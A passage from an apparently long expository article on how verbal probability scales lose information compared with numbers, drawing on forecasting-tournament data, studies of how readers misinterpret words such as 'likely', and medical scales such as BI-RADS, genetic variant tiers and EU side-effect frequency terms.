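This is half the extra Brier score, (m − p)². *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the general result for proper scores to Shuford and co-authors (1966) and Schervish (1989).

The loss varies widely with the reader's decision threshold. For beliefs spread evenly over "very unlikely", the Brier loss is 0.0019, so the average decision loss is 0.0009. Readers with thresholds outside 5% to 20% lose nothing, while a reader with a threshold of 12.5% loses 0.0188, twenty times the average.

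A scale with a poor Brier score can still lead to perfect decisions. A two-word scale split at 10% loses 73% of the variance of evenly spread beliefs, but a reader whose threshold is 10% loses no money by using it. With seven equal categories, which lose only 2% of the variance, the same reader loses $918 per forecast. If an analyst writes for one minister with one decision to make, and knows the minister's threshold, the best scale may be "worth acting on" and "not worth acting on".

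With several readers, a scale of k words can use k − 1 of their thresholds as cut points. Treatment thresholds in medicine are an obvious place to try this. When there are more thresholds than cut points, the designer can give more weight to the thresholds that matter, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes for judging medical risk models. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather forecasting model, makes a similar point about severe weather, where typical thresholds run from about 1% to 20%. A score that averages over all thresholds gives much of its weight to ones that hardly any reader of severe weather forecasts has. If thresholds are spread evenly over this range and beliefs over the whole scale, the directive's advantage and disadvantage nearly cancel, and its average loss is $767 per $1 million of harm, compared with $802 for seven equal categories.

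Matching cut points to thresholds works only if the word is the last thing the reader learns before deciding. Suppose the threshold is 20%, the analyst says "very unlikely", and the reader then gets independent evidence that doubles the odds. The reader should now act if the analyst's original belief was above 11.1%, but the word covers beliefs on both sides of that figure. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008) covers readers who combine a coarse starting probability with new evidence. It chooses the categories that minimize the average loss from the resulting decisions, instead of the squared error. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) limits the worst-case loss instead, which suits a designer who does not know how beliefs are distributed.

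### One word for 1 in 25 and one in a million

Coarse scales do the most damage when an event is improbable and its harm would be very large. "Almost no chance" covers both 4% and 0.0001%, although the first is 40,000 times the second. By contrast, the highest probability in "very unlikely" is only four times the lowest.

Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent a $10 billion disaster, so it is worth buying when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. Of the disasters that analysts describe as having "almost no chance", one in ten has a 4% chance and the rest have a one-in-a-million chance. The average is 0.4%, so a reader who hears only the phrase should buy the precaution every time. A reader who knows the exact probabilities would buy it one time in ten, which would cut the average cost per forecast from $10 million to about $1 million, including expected losses from the disasters left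 uncovered.

The Brier loss in this example is 0.00014, less than a twentieth of the directive's average loss for evenly spread beliefs. Anyone comparing Brier scores would find nothing wrong with the scale, even though it leads the reader to spend ten times too much.

Governments plan for risks this small. A hazard qualifies for Britain's national risk assessment if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The general minimum for the security risk assessment is 1 in 100,000 over the next year, according to another document from the Inquiry. On the yardstick in the UK Government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, "remote chance" would cover both minimums and a 1 in 25 chance.

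More words would help, but they would have to be spaced by ratio. Cut points at 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on down to one in a million would add five words at the bottom of the scale, and people would have to remember what each one meant. A number such as "about 1 in 20,000" is easier. Analysts may estimate such small chances poorly, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten still narrows the range far more than a phrase covering a factor of 40,000.

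### Are the extra digits only noise?

These calculations assume that the reporter's digits carry information. If they are false precision, as defenders of coarse scales suspect, rounding might lose nothing and might even remove errors.

The formula from Stephenson and colleagues turns this into a test. Within one category, let β be how much the actual frequency of events rises, on average, for each point that the stated probability rises. If the digits are fully accurate, β is 1, and if they are pure noise, β is 0. For a reader who takes stated probabilities at face value, replacing them with their average raises the Brier score by

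(2β − 1) × (variance of the stated probabilities within the category).

Rounding therefore helps this reader if β is below one half. But a reader who knows β can do better by moving each stated probability part of the way toward the category's average. If β is 0.5, for instance, a figure 10 points above the average moves to 5 points above it. (If the forecasts are also too high or too low overall, the reader corrects the average as well.) Compared with this adjustment, rounding raises the Brier score by β² times the variance, so it never helps a reader who knows β.

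The table shows both effects for stated probabilities spread evenly over "likely":

| Rise in actual frequency when the stated probability rises 10 points | Effect of rounding if the reader takes digits at face value | Effect of rounding if the reader knows how reliable they are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Loses 0.0052 | Loses 0.0052 |
| 5 points | None | Loses 0.0013 |
| 2 points | Gains 0.0031 | Loses 0.0002 |
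| 0 points | Gains 0.0052 | None |

Unreliable digits alone don't justify a coarse scale. Even digits that are mostly noise can be slightly useful to a reader who gives them little weight. An analyst may waver between 63% and 68%, but the events they put at 68% may still be more probable, on average, than those they put at 63%. Rounding helps only if readers would otherwise give the digits too much weight.

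People often defend vague estimates by saying that precise ones would bias decision-makers, but Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that researchers had rarely tested this. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to common verbal categories consistently made them less accurate. This suggests that forecasters' digits are usually informative enough to keep.

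Words could also help if they made the reporter more consistent. Suppose an analyst's stated numbers equal a well-calibrated belief plus a random error, and the reader takes them at face value. An error with a standard deviation of s adds s² to the average Brier score. With evenly spread beliefs, the Directive 203 words add 0.0033, the same as a random error with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If choosing among seven words removed an error larger than that, the words would be the better format.

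But an analyst who first thinks of a number and then looks up its word does not remove the error in that number, and near a cut point the conversion makes the error larger. Someone who wavers between 54% and 56% will write "roughly even chance" one day and "likely" the next, and a reader who uses the midpoints will move from 50% to 67.5%. A coarse scale reduces noise only if it makes the judgment itself more consistent. An agency could check this by giving analysts the same evidence twice, some weeks apart, and comparing how much their answers change with words and with numbers.

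## What has the use of words cost in intelligence forecasting?

Directive 203's seven words would lose little accuracy if beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and readers knew what each word covers. In practice, forecasts cluster near 0 and 100%, and readers often have their own idea of what "likely" means. Researchers have measured the effects of rounding and misreading separately, and misreading appears to cause the larger loss.

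### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The best data on rounding come from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

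The researchers replaced each percentage the forecasters had stated with the midpoint of its category, so that 92% became 87.5% on the Directive 203 scale. They also tried seven equal categories, which matched another official guide. Three equal categories stood for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and turned 92% into 83.3%. Two categories stood for phrases such as "we assess", which tell the reader only that something is probably true, and turned 92% into 75%.

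For each question, the researchers calculated a group's average Brier score before and after rounding. The table gives the mean percentage increase across questions, with the median in brackets:

| Forecasters | Directive 203 | Seven equal categories | Three equal categories | Two equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
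| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

"Superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year. Their means are large because they average percentage changes, which can be huge on easy questions. If everyone gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the exact Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding to seven equal categories changes 1% to 7.1% and raises the score to 0.0051, an increase of about 5,000% but only 0.005 in absolute terms. The medians are a better guide to the effect on a typical question.

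By that measure, forecasters lost about 1% by using the directive's words, and the best forecasters lost not quite 2%. In theory, the loss is 2% for calibrated, evenly spread beliefs. The tournament's forecasts were far from evenly spread, and 19% were exactly 0 or 100%. Such forecasts suit a scale with narrow categories at the ends, which explains why the directive's scale did better than seven equal categories for everyone except untrained people working alone.

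The three-category result matters because intelligence reports sometimes use confidence levels where a reader would expect a probability. A 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a guide to fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Officially, these labels describe the evidence, but a reader with nothing else to go on will probably take them as probabilities on a three-step scale.

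### Which number should stand for a word?

Part of the measured loss comes from using midpoints. Take the earlier example of calibrated beliefs clustered at the ends, with 80% of them within 10 points of 0 or 100%. The increase in the Brier score then depends heavily on the number a reader assigns to each word:

| Scale | Reader uses the midpoint | Reader uses the average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
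| Three equal categories | 17% | 6% |
| Two equal categories | 47% | 17% |

With two categories, the beliefs above 50% average 90%, but the midpoint of their category is 75%. Using the midpoint therefore creates a 15-point error, which adds 0.0225 to the average score, while merging the beliefs into two groups adds only 0.0133. Nearly two thirds of the apparent loss of accuracy from a very coarse scale can come from assigning the wrong numbers to its words.

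As a check, Friedman and colleagues rounded to the average forecast within each category instead of the midpoint, and report that their findings held. A reader of an intelligence report could rarely do the same, because it requires knowing how the forecasts on the question are distributed. The average is also not always the best number to use. If a forecaster is overconfident, a less extreme number will do better, and the midpoint may be less extreme than the average.

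### Were the fine distinctions real?

In the tournament, rounding forecasts between 57% and 71% to a single number made them less accurate, raising Brier scores by an average of 2.3%, and by 7.0% for superforecasters. Mark Lowenthal, the author of a standard textbook on intelligence, doubts that an analyst who says 7 in 10 instead of 6 in 10 is expressing more than a stronger gut feeling. If he were right, the rounding would not have reduced accuracy.

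Precision was harder to justify at the extremes. With seven equal categories, rounding forecasts below 14% or above 86% improved the median Brier score by 0.5%. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who said 0 or 100% would have done better to say 7 or 93%. Superforecasters, however, lost accuracy from rounding across the whole scale, including the extremes.

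Easy, short-term questions do not explain the results. The researchers separated out 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of the question's closing date. They divided the rest into three groups by time horizon and found broadly similar losses in each. The average time horizon was only 76 days, though, so the study cannot show whether an analyst should distinguish 60% from 65% for an event five years away.

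To compare types of question, the researchers found the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss. The average was 6.1, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. A question's region and topic did little to predict the number.

The same test gave an average of 11.3 categories for individual superforecasters, but only about 3.6 for an otherwise average forecaster outside that group, according to one of the study's regressions. That is weaker support for precision than the study's headline result. But the test understates how many categories people can use if they made few forecasts, because small losses are then hard to detect. One hour of training added about 0.65 of a category, and working in a team added about half a category. Education and numeracy made no clear difference, so Sherman Kent's "poets" have no special reason to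 avoid numbers.

The forecasters gave about three quarters of their forecasts in multiples of five percentage points. A scale with 21 steps, from 0% to 100%, would have been enough to express most of them.

These results come from tournament volunteers who forecast in numbers, which were rounded afterwards. An analyst who thinks in words from the start might judge differently. The test also assumes that readers know the official range for each word.

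### Do readers take the words as defined?

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report later said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

If Kennedy understood the phrase as 60% when it meant 30%, the misreading added 0.09 to the expected Brier score. Rounding would have done little harm if he had known what the words meant. On the Directive 203 scale, 30% is "unlikely", and a reader who used the midpoint of that range, 32.5%, would add only 0.0006.

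Fixed definitions are supposed to prevent such mistakes, but they only work if readers know them, and the organizations that publish scales define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the research, lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the IPCC, while the European Food Safety Authority uses 66–90%. In an American intelligence report, it means 55–80%.

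The psychologist David Budescu has led a series of experiments on the IPCC's wording, beginning with Budescu, Broomell and Por's *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and state the probability they think the authors meant. Some get no guidance, some can look up the official definitions, and some see the numbers in the sentence itself.

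In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues ran the test with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%. Most participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. The ranges people gave overlapped with the official ones by 18.5% on average when the definitions were available in a separate table, and by 33.6% when the numbers were in the sentence itself.

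People tend to interpret these words as probabilities closer to 50% than intended. In another of the group's studies, people on average took "likely" to mean 54% and "unlikely" to mean 44%, although the IPCC defines them as above 66% and below 33%. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some people reversed the intended order of the terms. It also notes that researchers unanimously criticize the use of probability words alone.

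The IPCC's nested ranges may be partly to blame, but the directive's ranges don't overlap. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested them on 924 members of the public, about half Australian. Each person read eight statements from real US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers of the reports meant.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to the full table, and a third could see the range by hovering over the word. The fourth saw the range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

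The original measure of agreement was harsh. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without this penalty, and also left out some incoherent answers that Wintle and colleagues had corrected:

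| What readers saw | Overlap with official range, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate inside official range, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range beside the word | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The rescoring raises every figure but barely changes the ranking. A range beside the word helped a lot, but a table of definitions helped just a little, mainly because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those given a link to the table ever clicked it, and those who did clicked it for about two of the eight statements.

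Readers disagreed more about what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" meant than about "likely" and "very likely". Their best estimates for "unlikely" averaged 29%, well inside the official range, but varied widely from person to person, and estimates for "very unlikely" varied just as much. An analyst who wants readers to interpret an estimate similarly may therefore do better to write that an attack is "likely" to fail than that it is "unlikely" to succeed, though this could also draw their attention to failure rather than success.

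### Misreading costs more than rounding

The Brier score makes it possible to compare the two losses. Rounding costs 0.0052 for evenly spread beliefs within "likely" or "unlikely". Misreading adds the squared error of readers' average interpretation, plus the variance of their interpretations around it. Wintle and colleagues give the figures needed for a rough estimate:

| Word | Average of official range | Readers' average | Standard deviation of readings | Loss from rounding | Added loss from misreading |
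|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 67.5% | 73% | 13 points | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Unlikely | 32.5% | 29% | 21 points | 0.005 | 0.044 |

On these figures, misreading adds about four times as much error as rounding for "likely" and more than eight times as much for "unlikely". Most of the error from misreading comes from disagreement between readers, because the average reader was only a few points out.

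The figures pool all four formats, so people who saw only the words probably did worse. But careless answers inflate the spread in any online survey, and officials who read intelligence every day may understand the terms better than the public does. The estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for rounding to be the bigger problem.

Printing the range beside each word, the obvious remedy, can cause a new misunderstanding. Mandel and Irwin point out that someone who reads "likely [55%–80%]" may think the analyst worked out that range for this event, when it only defines the word. The analyst's own range might be 75–85%, which falls partly under "likely" and partly under "very likely".

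They suggest dropping the words and printing only the analyst's range. They also describe a second experiment, which used NATO's scale and 1,202 people recruited online. Numerical ranges produced better agreement than words alone, whether or not a word appeared beside the range.

Another approach is to change the words' definitions to fit how people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. In one method, they asked many people for the number that best fits each word, then put the cut point between two words where people were equally likely to use either. People understood the resulting scales better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

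A scale based on popular usage can still have a proper score, since its categories are intervals. But its cut points may not fall where readers need to act, and people interpret extreme words too moderately for rare events. Wintle and colleagues also found that, on average, the public's use of the seven words was already fairly close to the directive's. New definitions can correct the average reading, but individual readers won't agree unless they learn the definitions.

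### How numbers change decisions

Critics of numerical estimates often worry that a figure such as 65% looks scientific and will tempt officials into taking risks. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman and colleagues tested this with 407 national security officials enrolled in advanced military courses and about 3,000 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike, or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw probabilities in words and others saw percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for going ahead and for waiting for more information.

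Stating probabilities as numbers did not encourage risk-taking. Among the online participants, it lowered average support for action by 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who saw only a middling version of the hostage rescue, support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the other 208 officials, who saw all three scenarios, support for action differed by only 0.10 points overall. The evidence that numbers made officials more cautious therefore depends heavily on one scenario.

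The researchers left open whether people were thinking more carefully or were reluctant to act on numbers. The studies of interpretation suggest a third explanation. The hostage scenario put the chance that the hostages were in the building at "likely" or 65%, and the chance of harming civilians at "unlikely" or 35%. Wintle's readers took these words to mean 73% and 29% on average. Anyone who read them that way would have thought the hostages more likely to be there, and civilians less likely to be harmed, than someone given the percentages. This may be why the percentages made people more cautious.

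Probability words can also imply advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. A minister who reads that success is "unlikely" may take this as advice not to try, even if a 30% chance would justify the attempt.

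In their experiments, using numbers hurt forecasters' credibility less than analysts might expect. When a low-probability forecast turned out badly, forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When a low-probability forecast was accurate, those who had used words had more credibility. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

### Do numbers make estimators overconfident?

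Friedman and colleagues found a disadvantage of numbers in their second experiment. Officials and online participants estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as one about whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and made a few forecasts. Half the design used percentages and half used seven words.

To compare the formats fairly, the researchers converted each word into the average percentage that people had given within that word's range on the same question. They rounded the numerical answers to the same averages, so extra digits could not help or hurt. People who used numbers still had worse Brier scores, by 14% among officials and 11% among online participants.

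The size of the gap depends on what the words are taken to mean. It fell to 8% and 5% when the researchers used the directive's ranges, and to 6% and 4% when they used typical meanings from an earlier review of how people interpret the terms.

People gave more extreme answers in numbers than in words. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% in numbers and 19 points away in words. Someone who is fairly sure may start from 100% and come down to 95%, but will choose "very likely" from a list of words. Most of the harm came from the weakest estimators. Without the bottom quarter, the gap shrank to 5% among officials, and in the better half of each sample it was no longer statistically significant.

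This result is compatible with the tournament study. Rounding a good forecaster's number discards information, while offering a careless estimator words can prevent an extreme answer. The second effect may well be larger for untrained people making quick guesses. An agency that employs skilled forecasters loses more information by rounding and benefits less from the protection against extreme answers.

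However, using words instead of numbers does not prevent overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, in surveys run from 2015 to 2023. Part of the data overlaps with the earlier experiment. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

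A reader who took "almost certain" to mean 95% would have a Brier score 0.073 worse on each of those judgments. That is more than twenty times the average loss from the directive's rounding when beliefs are evenly spread. The error would be the same if analysts had written "95%" instead.

The overconfidence was greater at the high end of the scale. Statements that officials called a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, far less often than "almost certain" statements were false. People also tended to favor whichever claim they were asked to judge. For example, half the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the reverse. The two averages should have added up to about 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. Readers of these officials' estimates should have discounted "almost certain"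 much more than "almost no chance", although giving the two phrases equally narrow ranges is reasonable in theory.

The surveys recorded officials' quick, intuitive answers, whereas finished intelligence goes through review. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that found the forecasts underconfident, and smaller American studies with mixed results. The surveys therefore probably overstate the errors in published assessments.

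A little training improved officials' scores. Before the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, about 6% better than the 0.291 of the 643 officials who did not get this information. That improvement is similar to the lower estimates of what people gained by using words, and training still lets officials report numbers. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Even the trained group did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

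### What agencies have done with numbers

Official guidance has often discouraged percentages. In January 2015, the same month as the revised Directive 203, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to portray likelihood. Friedman and colleagues counted 34 probability terms for analysts and readers to learn in the agency's guide.

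From 2004 to 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit printed a score out of ten beside each probability term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues summarize an account by Alan Barnes, who promoted the practice there. Members of the unit at first resisted using numbers, particularly percentages, because they feared readers would think someone had calculated them scientifically. They became used to the numbers, and Barnes thought the practice made people pay more attention to the judgments. Although Barnes was assessing a practice he had promoted, the unit's experience does show that an intelligence office can sustain it for eight years.

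Agencies could measure what they lose by using words if they recorded each judgment and its outcome. According to Friedman, most national security bureaucracies do not collect such data systematically, and the US intelligence community has traditionally resisted proposals to do so for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials in his study said this kind of feedback was new to them.

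## How do medical scales choose their categories?

An intelligence analyst rarely knows what each reader will do with the word "likely". Doctors more often know which choice a report will settle, such as whether to do a biopsy, so the designers of a medical scale can put a cut point where the best choice changes. Some scales do this, but others have cut points that match no particular decision. People also use medical labels for decisions the designers did not have in mind.

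### When is treatment worth the risk?

Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea of an action threshold into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. They considered a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease, where treatment helps patients who have it but harms those who don't. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation, which compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating.

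Let B be how much a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and H how much a patient without it loses. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains

pB − (1 − p)H

on average. This is positive when p is above H/(B + H).

Suppose treatment gives a sick patient nine extra weeks of good health and gives a healthy patient one week of side effects. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, about ten gain nine weeks and 90 lose one week, so the gains and losses cancel. This formula is the earlier rule of cost divided by loss, where H is the cost of the precaution and B + H is the loss it prevents.

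How probable a disease must be before doctors should treat it depends only on the ratio of the treatment's benefit to its harm, which varies widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. No single definition of "probable" could mark the right point to start treatment in both cases.

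The threshold also depends on what else the doctor can do. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and takes a tenth of a week from everyone tested. If p is the probability of disease, testing first and treating only those who test positive gains 8.2p − 0.2 weeks on average, while treating everyone gains 10p − 1. Testing is the best choice when p is between about 2.4% and 44%. Below that range the doctor should do nothing, and above it treat without testing. Once the test is available, the 10% threshold no longer separates any two actions, so a scale with a cut point there would be out of date.

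### Breast imaging and the 2% boundary

Radiologists describe mammograms with BI-RADS, a scale from the American College of Radiology (ACR). ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives both a likelihood of cancer and an action for each category:

| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2. Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
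| 3. Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4. Suspicious | 2–95% | Biopsy |
| 4A. Low suspicion | 2–10% | Biopsy |
| 4B. Moderate suspicion | 10–50% | Biopsy |
| 4C. High suspicion | 50–95% | Biopsy |
| 5. Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Two further categories cover incomplete examinations and cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

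The boundary at 2% is a true action threshold, because the recommendation changes there from waiting to biopsy. It also implies a value judgment, that finding a cancer now instead of at a later check is worth 49 times the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A woman who gives more weight to that harm might set her threshold at 5%, but she couldn't tell from the label "suspicious" or "4A" whether her risk is above or below 5%.

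Radiologists can at least check whether they are using the boundary correctly. The latest manual adds the outcomes of "probably benign" findings to the basic audit it recommends for each practice (ACR, 2025). If ten of 200 women given that label turn out to have cancer, the practice has probably been too reassuring.

The boundary between categories 2 and 3 also changes the recommended action, from routine screening to closer follow-up, but the boundaries above 2% don't change it. Categories 1 and 2 have the same recommended action and the same likelihood of cancer, and differ only in whether the radiologist describes a harmless finding. No score based on whether the woman has cancer could reward a radiologist for choosing correctly between them.

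Splitting category 4 is optional in the United States. ACR's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that a mammography report may add 4A, 4B or 4C, but that the Food and Drug Administration does not let these replace "suspicious". The 2025 manual extends the split to MRI scans. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (*BI-RADS v2025*, 2026) expect this to help with communication and auditing, though it leaves the recommendations unchanged. They cite MRI studies in which biopsies found cancer in 2.5% to 14.2% of 4A cases, 21.4% to 41.2% of 4B cases and 77.2% to 83.3% of 4C cases. All but the highest 4A figure fall within the official ranges.

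If every woman in category 4 gets a biopsy anyway, the split might seem pointless. It becomes useful when the biopsy finds nothing. Suppose a biopsy misses 2% of cancers and never raises a false alarm:

| Chance of cancer before the biopsy | Chance after a clear result |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 15% |

On these figures, a clear result brings everyone in 4A and 4B below the 2% boundary but leaves almost everyone in 4C above it. The doctor can stop worrying about the first two groups and should consider a second biopsy for the third. A doctor who knows only that the mammogram was "suspicious" can't tell which of these groups a patient is in.

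### Five tiers for genetic variants

When a laboratory finds an unusual change in a patient's DNA, called a variant, it assigns the variant to one of five tiers: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. A pathogenic variant causes disease. In the standard American scheme, published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology, "likely" means more than 90% certain.

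Many laboratories now reach the tiers by adding up points. In teaching slides from Mayo Clinic (2026), evidence that a variant is harmful earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on its strength, and evidence that it is harmless subtracts 1, 2 or 4. The slides cite a 2018 framework by Tavtigian and colleagues, which starts each variant at a 10% probability of being pathogenic and lets 8 points multiply the odds by 350. Each point therefore roughly doubles the odds. The table converts the points into probabilities and divides the middle tier in the way that 3billion's *VUS Is Not One Thing*, a page from a genetic testing company, describes:

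| Tier | Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | 99.4% or more |
| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90–98.8% |
| Uncertain, high | 4 to 5 | 68–81% |
| Uncertain, mid | 2 to 3 | 32–50% |
| Uncertain, low | 0 to 1 | 10–19% |
| Likely benign | −5 to −1 | 0.3–5% |
| Benign | −6 or less | 0.14% or less |

The gaps between these ranges do no harm, because laboratories award only whole points and no variant can fall into a gap.

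A 90% threshold suits a decision in which acting wrongly does nine times as much harm as acting rightly does good. That may be about right for removing a healthy organ to prevent cancer, but it is far too strict for a yearly scan, which might be worthwhile at 20%. The label "uncertain significance" is little help to a patient considering a scan, because it covers everything from 10% to 81%.

This is the main reason to divide the middle tier. The 2015 scheme permitted subdivisions but gave little guidance on them, and by 2024 four laboratories had been using three subclasses for 10 to 15 years. CAP Today's *Molecular pathology selected abstracts* summarizes their records. Variants that changed class were 4.3 times more likely to move toward benign than toward pathogenic. The high subclass was the least stable category, with 10.2% of its variants reclassified, compared with fewer than 1% in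 the benign and pathogenic tiers. A laboratory that can re-examine only some of its uncertain variants should therefore probably start with the high ones.

Subclasses do not distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A variant that nobody has studied scores 0, and so does one with strong evidence on each side, so both go into the low subclass. Yet a single new experiment might settle the first and leave the second in dispute.

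The revision that would make the points official was still unfinished in 2026. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of a draft that proposes the three subclasses. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, which specifies how computers should store the new classifications, carries a warning that it "may change significantly". Meanwhile, ACMG (2026) has separately advised laboratories on how to report uncertain variants and explain them to doctors and patients. British laboratories already have a table of required points in guidelines from ACGS (2024), the professional body for clinical genomic scientists.

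Patients can also mistake the tier for their own chance of falling ill. Many people who carry a pathogenic variant never develop the disease. If a variant is 90% likely to be pathogenic, and pathogenic variants in that gene make 60% of carriers ill, the patient's risk from the variant is 54%. Even when the laboratory's label is correct, it doesn't give the patient the risk of illness they need to make a decision.

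### "Common" and "rare" side effects

European Union guidelines define five words for how often a medicine causes a side effect:

| Word | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | More than 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Each cut point is ten times the one below it. This spacing suits small risks much better than the scale in Directive 203, which would label everything in the bottom three rows "almost no chance".

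Patients don't read the words this way, and their errors seem much larger than misreadings of "likely" in intelligence reports. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports four studies with more than 750 people, in which the words led to "gross overestimation of risk". A research summary from the Canadian Medical Association gives the average interpretation of "common" as 59% and of "rare" as 10%. The second figure is 100 times the highest frequency that "rare" officially covers.

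In a 2016 survey of 1,003 adults in England, people's estimates formed two separate clusters, one for words such as "common" and "likely" and one for words such as "uncommon" and "unlikely". Many readers may therefore learn little more from the five official words than whether a risk is high or low.

The cut points between categories are round numbers that don't match any particular decision. They could hardly match one, because the risk a patient should accept depends on how bad the side effect is and how much the medicine helps. Suppose a drug prevents a heart attack in 2 of every 100 people who take it, and a patient considers muscle pain one tenth as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking if it causes muscle pain in fewer than 20 people in 100. If the label lists muscle pain as "common", which officially means at most 10 in 100, the patient should take the drug, but will refuse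 it if they think "common" means 59 in 100.

Now suppose the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, which lowers the acceptable risk to 2%. If the leaflet calls it "rare", the patient should still take the drug, but anyone who reads "rare" as 10% will refuse again. If the leaflet calls it "common", even a reader who knows the definition can't tell whether to take it, because the range includes risks both above and below 2%.

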